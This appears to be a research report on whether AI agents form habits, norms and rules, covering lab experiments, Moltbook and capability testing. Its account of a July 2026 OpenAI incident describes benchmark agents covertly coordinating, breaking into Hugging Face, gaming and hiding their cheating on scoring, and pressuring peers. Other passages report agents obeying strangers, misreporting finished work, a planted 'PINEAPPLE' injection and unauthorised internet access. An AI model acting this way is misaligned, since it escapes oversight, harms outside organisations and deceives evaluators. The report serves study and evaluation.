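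Agents that enforce rules also need to know who is entitled to give orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to cause trouble for agents that had email, chat and a command line. Their 11 case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, were vulnerable to false identities, or reported finishing work they hadn't finished. Agents also resisted some attempts at manipulation. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. But an agent that fines rule-breakers would be of little use if a stranger could cancel a fine by claiming to be in charge. A monitor also has to act without being asked, which these agents rarely did without detailed instructions, even though they had timers that let them.

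### Which groups reached rules

The grammar of institutions separates habits, norms and rules, and gives the following ranking.

| Experiment | What people supplied | What the agents decided | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Letters, points, pairing and memory | Which letter to use | Habit |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | The game, the groups and the questions | What counts as an acceptable contribution | Norm |
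| Faulkner and colleagues | Candidates' personalities and the voting method | Whose policy to follow | Norm |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Both groups and the price of sanctions | Which group to join and whom to sanction | Norm, with optional penalties |
| Akkil and colleagues | Constitution, jobs and the 70% vote | New articles | Rules on paper |
| Rehm | The possible actions, majority vote and automatic enforcement | The content of laws and penalties | Enforceable rules |

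Rehm's agents come closest to Ostrom's definition of a rule, because they decided together on penalties that then took effect. But software watched for offenders and imposed the penalties, so the experiment didn't test whether agents would do either job themselves, and the problem of who compensates the monitor never arose. A harder version would leave enforcement to the agents, use models from several companies and replace the founding agents one at a time, including any that monitored the others.

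## Observing Moltbook, a social network of agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a version of Reddit for AI agents. Agents could post, comment, vote and start communities, while people were invited only to watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold for personal assistants created by Peter Steinberger. Agents on Moltbook could write anything, unlike those in most laboratory experiments, so the site seemed to show what agents do when nobody sets them a task.

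An agent joined when its owner told it to read the site's instruction file. Following those instructions, the agent added Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer in the scaffold that regularly wakes the agent and gives it a checklist. At each check-in, the agent downloaded the latest checklist from Moltbook's server, read the feed, and perhaps commented or posted. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* says agents decided for themselves whether to write anything. They checked in about every four hours until 5 February, when Moltbook changed the interval to 30 minutes.

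Moltbook grew very fast. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, counted the agents that had posted or started a community. The number rose from 217 to 3,627 on 30 January alone, and reached 12,684 by the end of the next day. Registrations are a much less reliable measure of growth. The site reported more than 1.6 million registered agents by 5 February, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database, according to Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Wiz's Gal Nagli had told his agent to register a million accounts as a test, which could explain more than half of the total.

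### Religions, a strike and a bug report

On 29 January, a post announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Its religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god and a scripture that its prophets kept adding to. The founding agent's owner said this had happened "while I slept". A rival religion, Emergence, recruited by leaving invitations under hundreds of posts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that there were 50 religious communities by 5 February. Although Crustafarianism made international news, its community had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

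Other agents tried politics and business. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed that agents strike against the companies that supply AI models by switching to open-source models for 24 hours. The organisers provisionally chose 1 March, and two other agents offered to join. Agents and their owners also built online services such as ClawTasks, a site for hiring agents to do small jobs. Scott Alexander wrote in *Moltbook* that every such project he had seen seemed to involve a human.

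In one of the more practical posts, an agent named CircuitDreamer reported a flaw in how Moltbook counted votes that arrived at the same moment, and included working code that sent 50 votes at once. A flaw like this may explain how some posts got over 700,000 upvotes on a site with about 27,000 active agents. Unlike a manifesto, the report made a claim that anyone could check by running the code. But finding such a bug is ordinary work for a 2026 model, and we don't know whether the owner asked the agent to look for it.

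Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen, but later described it as a "dumpster fire". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, wasn't surprised by it. He pointed out that models learn from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post there will write something like a Reddit comment with science fiction themes.

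Mollick's view of the religions fits the earlier evidence better. Alexander notes that AIs left without a task often start vague spiritual movements, and Jiang and colleagues mention that agents in Project Sid, the 2024 Minecraft experiment, had a religion based on pasta. Someone who knew both facts might have given an 80% chance that a large forum of agents would produce a religion, so the result carried about 0.3 bits of surprise. The speed of the site's growth was probably harder to predict, but it depended on how many people chose to connect an agent.

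### Many posts, few conversations

Jiang and colleagues sorted the 44,411 posts from before 1 February by topic. Two people labelled a sample of 381 posts, and a language model that agreed with them 92% of the time labelled the rest. Socialising, such as greetings and casual chat, was the largest category at 32%. Posts about agents' identity, memory or consciousness made up 11%, and politics 1.4%. One agent wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts less than ten seconds apart, about a tenth of the total.

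Zhang and colleagues describe a much richer society, in which governance, trade, mutual aid and religion all appeared within days. They found these by searching for keywords, and counted 99,952 mentions of governance. Such a search can also count a joke that uses a word like "vote". The contrast with Jiang and colleagues' 1.4% shows how much the method matters, although the two studies cover different periods and define their categories differently.

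The same researchers also measured whether agents talked to each other, as did Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*, which covered two weeks, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) in *Form Without Function*, which covered 40 days. Reciprocity here means the share of links that go both ways, where a link means that one agent has replied to another at least once.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
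|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 5 February | 10 February | 9 March |
| Posts | 137,485 | 226,938 | 1,312,238 |
| Comments | 345,580 | 447,043 | 6.7 million |
| Reciprocity | 4.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Replies to a post, not to another comment | 88.8% of comments | 93.8% of comments | all comments in 85.6% of threads |
| Deepest chain of replies | 4 | (not given) | 47 |

On human platforms, reciprocity is usually between 20% and 60%. Missing data explains some of the difference between those rates and Moltbook's. If a researcher's copy of the site is missing half of the links at random, half of the remaining links that were returned will appear unreturned, so a true rate of 8% looks like 4%. Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of the comments, and Zhang and colleagues' archive must also have been far from complete, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on one day in early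 February. But reciprocity was still low in Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger collection, so the basic finding of low reciprocity is probably right.

Spam also affects the averages. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments up to 5 February, almost all of them on that day. Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. A script that comments on thousands of posts gets few replies, so site-wide averages make ordinary members look less sociable than they were.

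Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that another reason for the lack of conversation was that nobody had asked the agents to converse. They found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies until about 1 March. The new version made replying the first priority, but authors took part in 13.1% of their own threads before the change and 12.7% after. The data cover only four days after the change, so this is weak evidence that instructions weren't the main problem.

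They also treat fast replies as a sign that agents weren't really reading, since half of all first comments came within 55 seconds. I don't find this convincing, because if 10,000 agents each check in every four hours, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average, and a model can read and answer a short post in a few seconds. The content of the replies is better evidence, because a program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection between 65% of comments and the posts they answered.

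### Telling agents from their owners

Li tried to separate agents that ran themselves from those that people were steering. An agent that follows a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person who tells an agent to post will do so at odd times. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

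Li measured how irregularly each Moltbook account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 3.5 and 4.5 hours give 0.09, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

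These shares are much less reliable than they look. Suppose an agent checks in every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, with no human involvement. Its coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts at a quarter of its check-ins scores 0.87, which Li counts as unclear. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to count as autonomous.

The schedule changed on 5 February, during the two weeks Li studied, which also distorts the scores. An agent that posted at every check-in for two days on the old schedule and one day on the new one would score about 1.17. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though it had only followed its schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of their study, counting comments as well as posts, and found that 99 had irregular timing. The busiest account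 had made 58,995 posts and comments, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which no person could do by hand.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because an owner can schedule an agent and still dictate every topic. Li's method also leaves out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts.

Li's main check on the method used a shutdown of about 44 hours in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. This contradicts Li's explanation elsewhere that the autonomous share was high after the restart because timer-driven agents resumed before people did. Li also found that promotional language and the owner's profile had almost no relation to timing, and took this to mean that these signals measure different kinds of human influence, but we'd expect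 the same result if timing didn't measure human influence at all.

Li then traced each of six famous themes to the first account that posted it. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, but only four of the six had posted enough to classify. If an account's timing had nothing to do with whether it started a theme, and each account had a 15.3% chance of being autonomous, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the four was autonomous. We can therefore learn very little from this result.

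Other evidence supports Li's conclusion better. Many agents used the phrase "my human", which was in Moltbook's instructions. Wiz's researchers found that anyone with some technical skill could post as any agent. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots were linked to marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

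An agent on Moltbook follows somebody's instructions even on a day when nobody prompts it. *No Agent's Land* reproduces a study by the security company 10a Labs, which explains that owners write files setting an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. 10a Labs calls the result "delegated agency", meaning that the agent chooses its words within limits that a person set. That describes most of Moltbook better than a division into real agents and puppets. We'd need to see those files to know how surprising a post was, and outsiders can't see them.

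Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and inferred that people ran most agents interactively. The timing suggests this, but OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so an agent may stop because its owner closes the laptop.

### Founding without continuing

After the site's first weekend, Alexander concluded that its agents were "much better at founding things than continuing them". He had seen new religions appear constantly, and a few agents complain about spam without doing much about it. He attributed this to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of about four hours, which meant its religions were about as developed as one a person could found in four hours. He doubted that such agents could organise a strike a month ahead, and said even a small strike would make him take Moltbook more seriously.

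There seems to be no report that the strike happened. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48% around 1 March, but this doesn't show that it did. The plan was to change models for a day, not to stop posting, and agents had just received an instruction in the rewritten checklist not to post merely because some time had passed.

Most of the groups and their members also disappeared quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that 47.3% of communities died within an hour of their creation. Jiang and colleagues counted 6,985 new communities in a single hour on 30 January, so scripts probably created many of them, perhaps without anyone intending them to last. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped by 9 March, but they counted an agent as stopped after only two days of silence, which would include one that posted weekly. A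 longer study, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), found tens of thousands of accounts that lasted less than two weeks and only hundreds that lasted three months or more.

Alexander noticed a few agents becoming influencers, such as Eudaemon_0, which campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that influence didn't last. Agents hardly changed in response to one another, and the site had no shared memory to help a group build on what it had already agreed.

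Alexander's description was right, but his explanation is harder to confirm. A strike takes very little work on the day, since each agent only has to change one setting. For the strike to happen, each agent mainly needs a note of the date, a scaffold that brings up the note on 1 March, and an owner who allows the change. With such a scaffold and owner, an agent with a four-hour time horizon could easily do its part.

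Alexander's explanation also implies that groups should last longer as models improve. By autumn, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, so if time horizons were the main limit, Moltbook should have developed longer-lasting groups.

### What Moltbook became

Meta bought the site in March. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, and that Meta praised the site's directory for connecting agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that activity surged at launch, then settled at a much lower but steady level after mid-February. One of the largest communities, with 231,784 posts, was mbc20, named after a format for creating crypto tokens. The philosophy and consciousness communities had fewer than 18,000 posts each.

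On 1 October, the Brazilian magazine Exame collected 24,538 posts from across the site's history. The table uses figures from Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) to compare the launch period with June to September.

| Share of sampled posts | Launch period | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| By the ten busiest accounts | 6% | 52% |
| On consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Referring to Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
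| On building and running agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| On security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

Religious talk clearly fell, but the 16.7% figure is doubtful. Li had found Crustafarianism in only 0.51% of posts before the shutdown, so Exame's keywords probably also matched posts about other things. The remaining 0.7% is about 85 posts in the sample, and we can't tell from that count whether the church still had members or agents were just mentioning it.

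Moltbook had 2.92 million registered agents by October, but had linked only 214,000 of them to a verified owner. The most upvoted posts in September were about practical problems, such as commands that stay in a queue after an agent has lost permission to run them. Such posts may be useful, but they don't make Moltbook a society of agents.

Better models therefore didn't produce lasting groups on Moltbook. This is weak evidence against time horizons being the whole explanation. A church can't survive if owners switch off its members, however capable the agents are, and most owners seem to have lost interest within weeks. None of these studies had data on which model each account used, so they don't show whether agents with better models stayed longer.

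The site didn't develop much enforcement either. Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, yet an account called vina averaged 410 a day. It may have had permission, but if it didn't, the limit wasn't being enforced. Agents could have punished bad behaviour with downvotes, but they hardly ever did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that had posted the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents sometimes objected in words, and Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of responses to attack posts as warnings or reports. That might be the beginning of a norm, but no one was responsible for acting on the warnings.

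### The missing comparison

An open platform can produce far more varied behaviour than a laboratory, including behaviour that no researcher thought to test. CircuitDreamer's bug report is one example. In another, an agent hid instructions in a post telling readers to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and their names, to see which of them would obey. One clear case shows that a behaviour is possible, but we can't learn from watching the site how often the same agents would repeat it, or whether they needed each other to do it.

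Even measurements of the whole site are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that Moltbook shares many statistical patterns with human communities, based on more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. For instance, a few accounts do most of the writing, and interest in a post fades much as it does in human communities. But a feed that mostly shows new and popular posts could create such patterns even if the agents ignored one another.

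Moltbook's operators came closest to running an experiment when they changed the agents' instructions several times. On 8 February they limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day posts and comments fell from 33 to four, a drop so large that it is hard to explain without the new limits.

The causes of other changes are less clear. After a rule of 14 February against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, such posts there fell by 83%. But their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that total posting in the community fell by about 80% and the rule explains little of the drop. The 48% fall around 1 March followed a week in which posts had more than doubled, so part of it may have been the end of that surge.

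Researchers would have learned much more if Moltbook had given the new instructions to half of its agents, chosen at random, and left the others on the old ones. This would have been fairly easy, because every agent downloaded its checklist from the same server.

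## The July 2026 incident in which 1,200 agents organised themselves

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in the July 2026 incident apart, unlike the agents that people sent to Moltbook to talk to each other. It had started tens of thousands of runs of ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents attack known software flaws, and each agent had its own task and no permitted way to contact the others. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service they shared for installing software. About 700 of those agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also tried to cheat the test's scoring.

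*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

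### A founder, a successor and recruiters

The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task, because the flaw it was supposed to use couldn't produce a working attack. It realized this after several hours, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and left a request for ideas where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave its notes to the new agent, reasoning that it could "take over research". The new agent then split the group's work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier.

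Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that began with the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents.

The successor sent only one in ten assignments, so Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* overstates its control by calling it the "new boss" of a "sprawling hierarchy". Most agents also had their own reasons to take part. Of 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour, an AI classifier tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour.

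Some projects needed an agent to risk its own task. The successor made several long-running agents recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might end their runs. One volunteer hesitated, and another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

Agents often had little to lose by making these sacrifices. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets, and some volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a passing score. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had invented one of the experiments backed out when its own turn came, after calculating the risks.

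### Signals that agents kept and broke

The agents developed signals for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to tell agents to end an activity. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a project or a shared file. Wijk and colleagues classed about 3,800 messages as coordination, a category that also includes plans and claims to a task. That is 5% or 6% of the messages. In most of the others, agents shared information or asked questions.

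In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a copy, but by the team's practice only the owner could replace the file. The agent looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and left the restored file as it was. The agent had used a precedent to decide when it could make an exception, which is more than following a fixed signal.

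One agent also obeyed a veto made on ethical grounds. It had asked the board for consent to email a real person and request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were using systems they had no right to use, so the veto shows that an agent would obey a peer, but not that the group kept to ethical limits.

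At other times the signals failed. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and planned to change it back and post a VETO. A third noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold but decided to respect it anyway.

On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Within an hour, agents had begun signing messages cryptographically, so readers could check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. False identities had fooled some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, whereas these agents built a partial defence against them. It was partial because a signature doesn't show that the sender is entitled to give orders, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without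 checking the signature.

### Habits and norms without penalties

Words like "veto" and "owner" make a group sound more orderly than it may be, so the table uses the grammar of institutions to describe two of the signals and the personal mailboxes that some agents created. The agents didn't write their practices out in this form, so the wording is a reconstruction from what they did.

| Part | Mailbox | HOLD | VETO |
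|---|---|---|---|
| Who | An agent that expects replies | Everyone except the owner | The agent that made a proposal |
| May, must or must not | (none) | Must not | Must not |
| Does what | Makes a folder for them | Change the shared item | Go ahead |
| When | The main board is crowded | Until the owner lifts the hold | After another agent objects |
| Or else | (none) | (none) | (none) |
| Kind | Habit | Norm | Norm |

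The mailboxes spread much as conventions do in laboratory experiments. No agent used the first one. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and then other agents copied it. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes had received about 19,500 entries. Since nearly all the agents were copies of one model, some of the later ones may also have had the idea independently.

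None of the three practices seems to meet Ostrom's test for a rule. Wijk and colleagues describe no agreed penalties and no agent assigned to watch for offenders or punish them. An agent whose hold others had ignored could complain or try to undo the change, and recruiters could apply pressure, but the group had not agreed on any of these as a penalty. The absence of penalties from the account is only moderate evidence that the group had none, because the investigators searched all the transcripts for team structures but had little time to read the results.

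The evidence is mixed on whether the organisation could outlast its members. The founder's handover worked, and the board kept growing. But early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The 11 agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the intrusion's most important coordinators were all gone by then, but on 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the remaining work.

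OpenAI staff disabled the board early on 20 July, about 11 days after the founder's first message. By then it showed few recent signs of organised work. The investigators' copy runs to 19 July, but only 44 of its 3,854 coordination messages fall outside the week of 7 to 13 July. The true number outside that week may be higher, since thousands of the later entries didn't fit any category. A later group of agents found the board and started signing messages as the first group had, so at least one practice lasted beyond that week. Nobody has reported whether they also obeyed HOLD and VETO.

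The group therefore had roles, habits and norms, and some of these survived a change of members. It does not qualify as an institution in the stricter sense because it had no known means of enforcement. But unlike the agents in Rehm's fishery, these agents were not given a system for voting or enforcement, and they created the roles and signals themselves.

### What surprised Cotra, and who had seen it coming

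Cotra wrote afterwards that she had been very wrong about five things when the investigation began. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had suspected that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled. She had thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but most wanted to learn how the test was scored. She was also surprised that agents were willing to risk their own tasks for others, and by how much effort they put into hiding their cheating. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

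She doesn't seem to have published probabilities for any of this beforehand, so we can't express her surprise in bits. She made two of her five mistakes, about the scale and the messages, simply because outsiders didn't know what had already happened at OpenAI.

According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and over time such notes grew into a message board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised board during ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' traffic brought the shared service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the old board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

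Someone who knew all this on 7 July might have given a 90% chance that the agents would create another board, so its appearance would carry only 0.15 bits of surprise. The same person might have given a 10% chance that the agents would have coordinators, recruiters and signed messages within a week, a result carrying 3.3 bits. Both probabilities are guesses made after the event, but they illustrate why people who knew the history could find the messages unsurprising and the organisation surprising.

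Training also explains part of what happened. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In some training runs, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and the training reinforced this. Nobody told the 1,200 agents to organise, but their training had made it more likely that they would. The training text also includes writing by engineers, who commonly use terms such as "owner" and "hold".

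The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. We should expect much less of this behaviour from agents that can finish their work in the intended way.

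### How much the organisation achieved

By 13 July the agents hadn't found a general way to deceive the scoring, which was their main goal. Before the intrusion began, most of the activity on the board was aimed at a check that OpenAI wasn't running. The agents had inferred from a published paper that the check existed, and they kept working on that assumption for days. Sharing information also spread a mistake, as it did with the AI Village's imaginary contact list.

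Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But they think the group reached several intermediate goals that a single agent, even a very long-running one, probably couldn't have reached. The best evidence for this comes from the experiments in which an agent sent information to the board after its own run had ended, since an agent working alone would have had nobody to receive it.

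The intrusion is weaker evidence for the value of organisation. One agent made the first two important discoveries and another made the third. Hundreds of others then used these discoveries. A large group that shares its results can produce this pattern without any leader. Suppose each of 700 agents independently has a 0.5% chance of making a discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%, and a single message can then share it with everyone. Finding out what the coordinators added would require comparing this group with one that had a message board but no coordinators.

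The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, because many of them ran to millions of tokens. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and one copy invented differences between two sets of data. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately, since copies of the same model had taken part in the incident.

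Despite these problems, the scale of the communication is well established. In a check of 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to a likely author. It is less certain whether a given message was an assignment, or whether an agent acted out of concern for its peers, because these are matters of interpretation. The estimate that the successor sent 10% of assignments is less certain for the same reason. OpenAI also set the period under study and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they flag.

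### A rough base rate

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same test and the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

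*From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then widened its review to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four incidents arose in tests built by one outside partner, so they may reflect that company's mistakes more than any general tendency of the models. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because many of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach anything outside.

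AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high. Sharma reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the model in AISI's runs was deliberately given internet access. Because the two rates differ so much, neither is much use for predicting what agents will do in a different setting.

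None of these figures is a base rate for agents organising themselves. Anthropic was looking for agents accessing the internet, not for messages between them, and it describes no contact between agents in its three original incidents. If there were between 20,000 and 90,000 agents at OpenAI, the 1,200 on the board were 1% to 6% of them. But the incident is closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones, because once one agent had founded the board, the others only had to find it.

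Commentators disagreed about whether the cases formed a pattern. Willison (2026) thought they were becoming "something of a pattern", while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, replied in effect that two disclosures in nine days weren't enough to establish one across the industry. Willison's view looks better for unauthorised access now that AISI has also reported a case. Evidence of improvised message boards has come repeatedly from OpenAI since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports involving other companies' agents. The 1,200-agent incident is the only well-documented case of a group with coordinators, recruiters and vetoes.

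One well-documented case proves that such organisation is possible, so forecasters can no longer give it a probability near zero. It doesn't establish how often other agents would do the same, or which conditions mattered. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and scaffold it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym, but it didn't report whether they also made agents less likely to organise. The original experiment would be hard to repeat because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers.

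## How to test whether a capability has been reached

Nobody planned the July 2026 incident as a test of whether agents can organise themselves, so it had no forecast, no comparison group and no second run. A planned trial can have all three. The questions about forecasts, human contribution, recurrence and real effects then become a procedure:

1. Write down the claim, the threshold for success and a forecast before the trial.
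2. Decide what help people may give, and log all of it.
3. Repeat the trial often enough to estimate a success rate.
4. Run controls, to see whether something simpler than the claimed ability produces the same result.
5. Report every attempt, including failures and abandoned runs.
6. Have outsiders confirm the effect.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues followed most of these steps. They took the main questions of two AI research papers that weren't yet public, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each one. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and one of the original researchers then graded it. The two agent-written papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

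Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave a median probability of 30% for at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections carry about 0.5 bits of surprise if we treat them as one event. The agents' technical progress was probably more surprising. Nine of 11 forecasters expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and overcame all but one of the technical obstacles they met.

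The researchers stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the scaffold, to give the agents an extra day, and to ask them to rewrite drafts that were hard to understand. This help could have explained a pass, but the papers failed despite it, which makes the negative result stronger. The trial still covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But when the researchers repeated one project with a different model and scaffold, it failed in much the same way.

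### Fixing the claim and the human help

A claim such as "agents can publish an app by themselves" is too vague to test. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. Kapoor and colleagues say that blaming the crash on the infrastructure instead of the agent is a judgement call.

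It's better to make such decisions before anyone knows the result. The testers can list the obstacles that people may remove, such as a check that the user is human, and say that any other help makes the run a failure. They should record when and why each person stepped in, and exactly what that person told the agent. With such a log, nobody has to infer human involvement from the timing of an agent's posts, as researchers tried to do on Moltbook.

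Testers should also specify in the claim how good the result has to be. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number. The approval was a real effect outside the conversation but weak evidence of quality. Testing whether the agent could make a good app would have required people to use and judge it.

Outside confirmation is also important when a company tests its own model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores after the announcement, including a coding score that rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. That change is trivial, but two Stanford researchers also complained that OpenAI's technical document for the model didn't give the number of items in one internal test. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of a score might be luck.

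### How many successes are enough

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *pⁿ*. We can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate for which such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that remains is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, uses the same calculation to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

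| Successes in a row | Success rate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Twenty successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 86%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives 83.2% for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between the lower and upper bounds. Either convention is fine if testers choose it in advance.

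However, requiring a perfect streak can fail a good agent. Suppose the claim is that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. Either 14 successes in 14 runs or at least 28 in 30 would establish this with 95% confidence. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 49% chance of passing the 14-run test, but an 81% chance of passing the 30-run test. Longer tests are less likely to fail good agents because they can allow a few failures.

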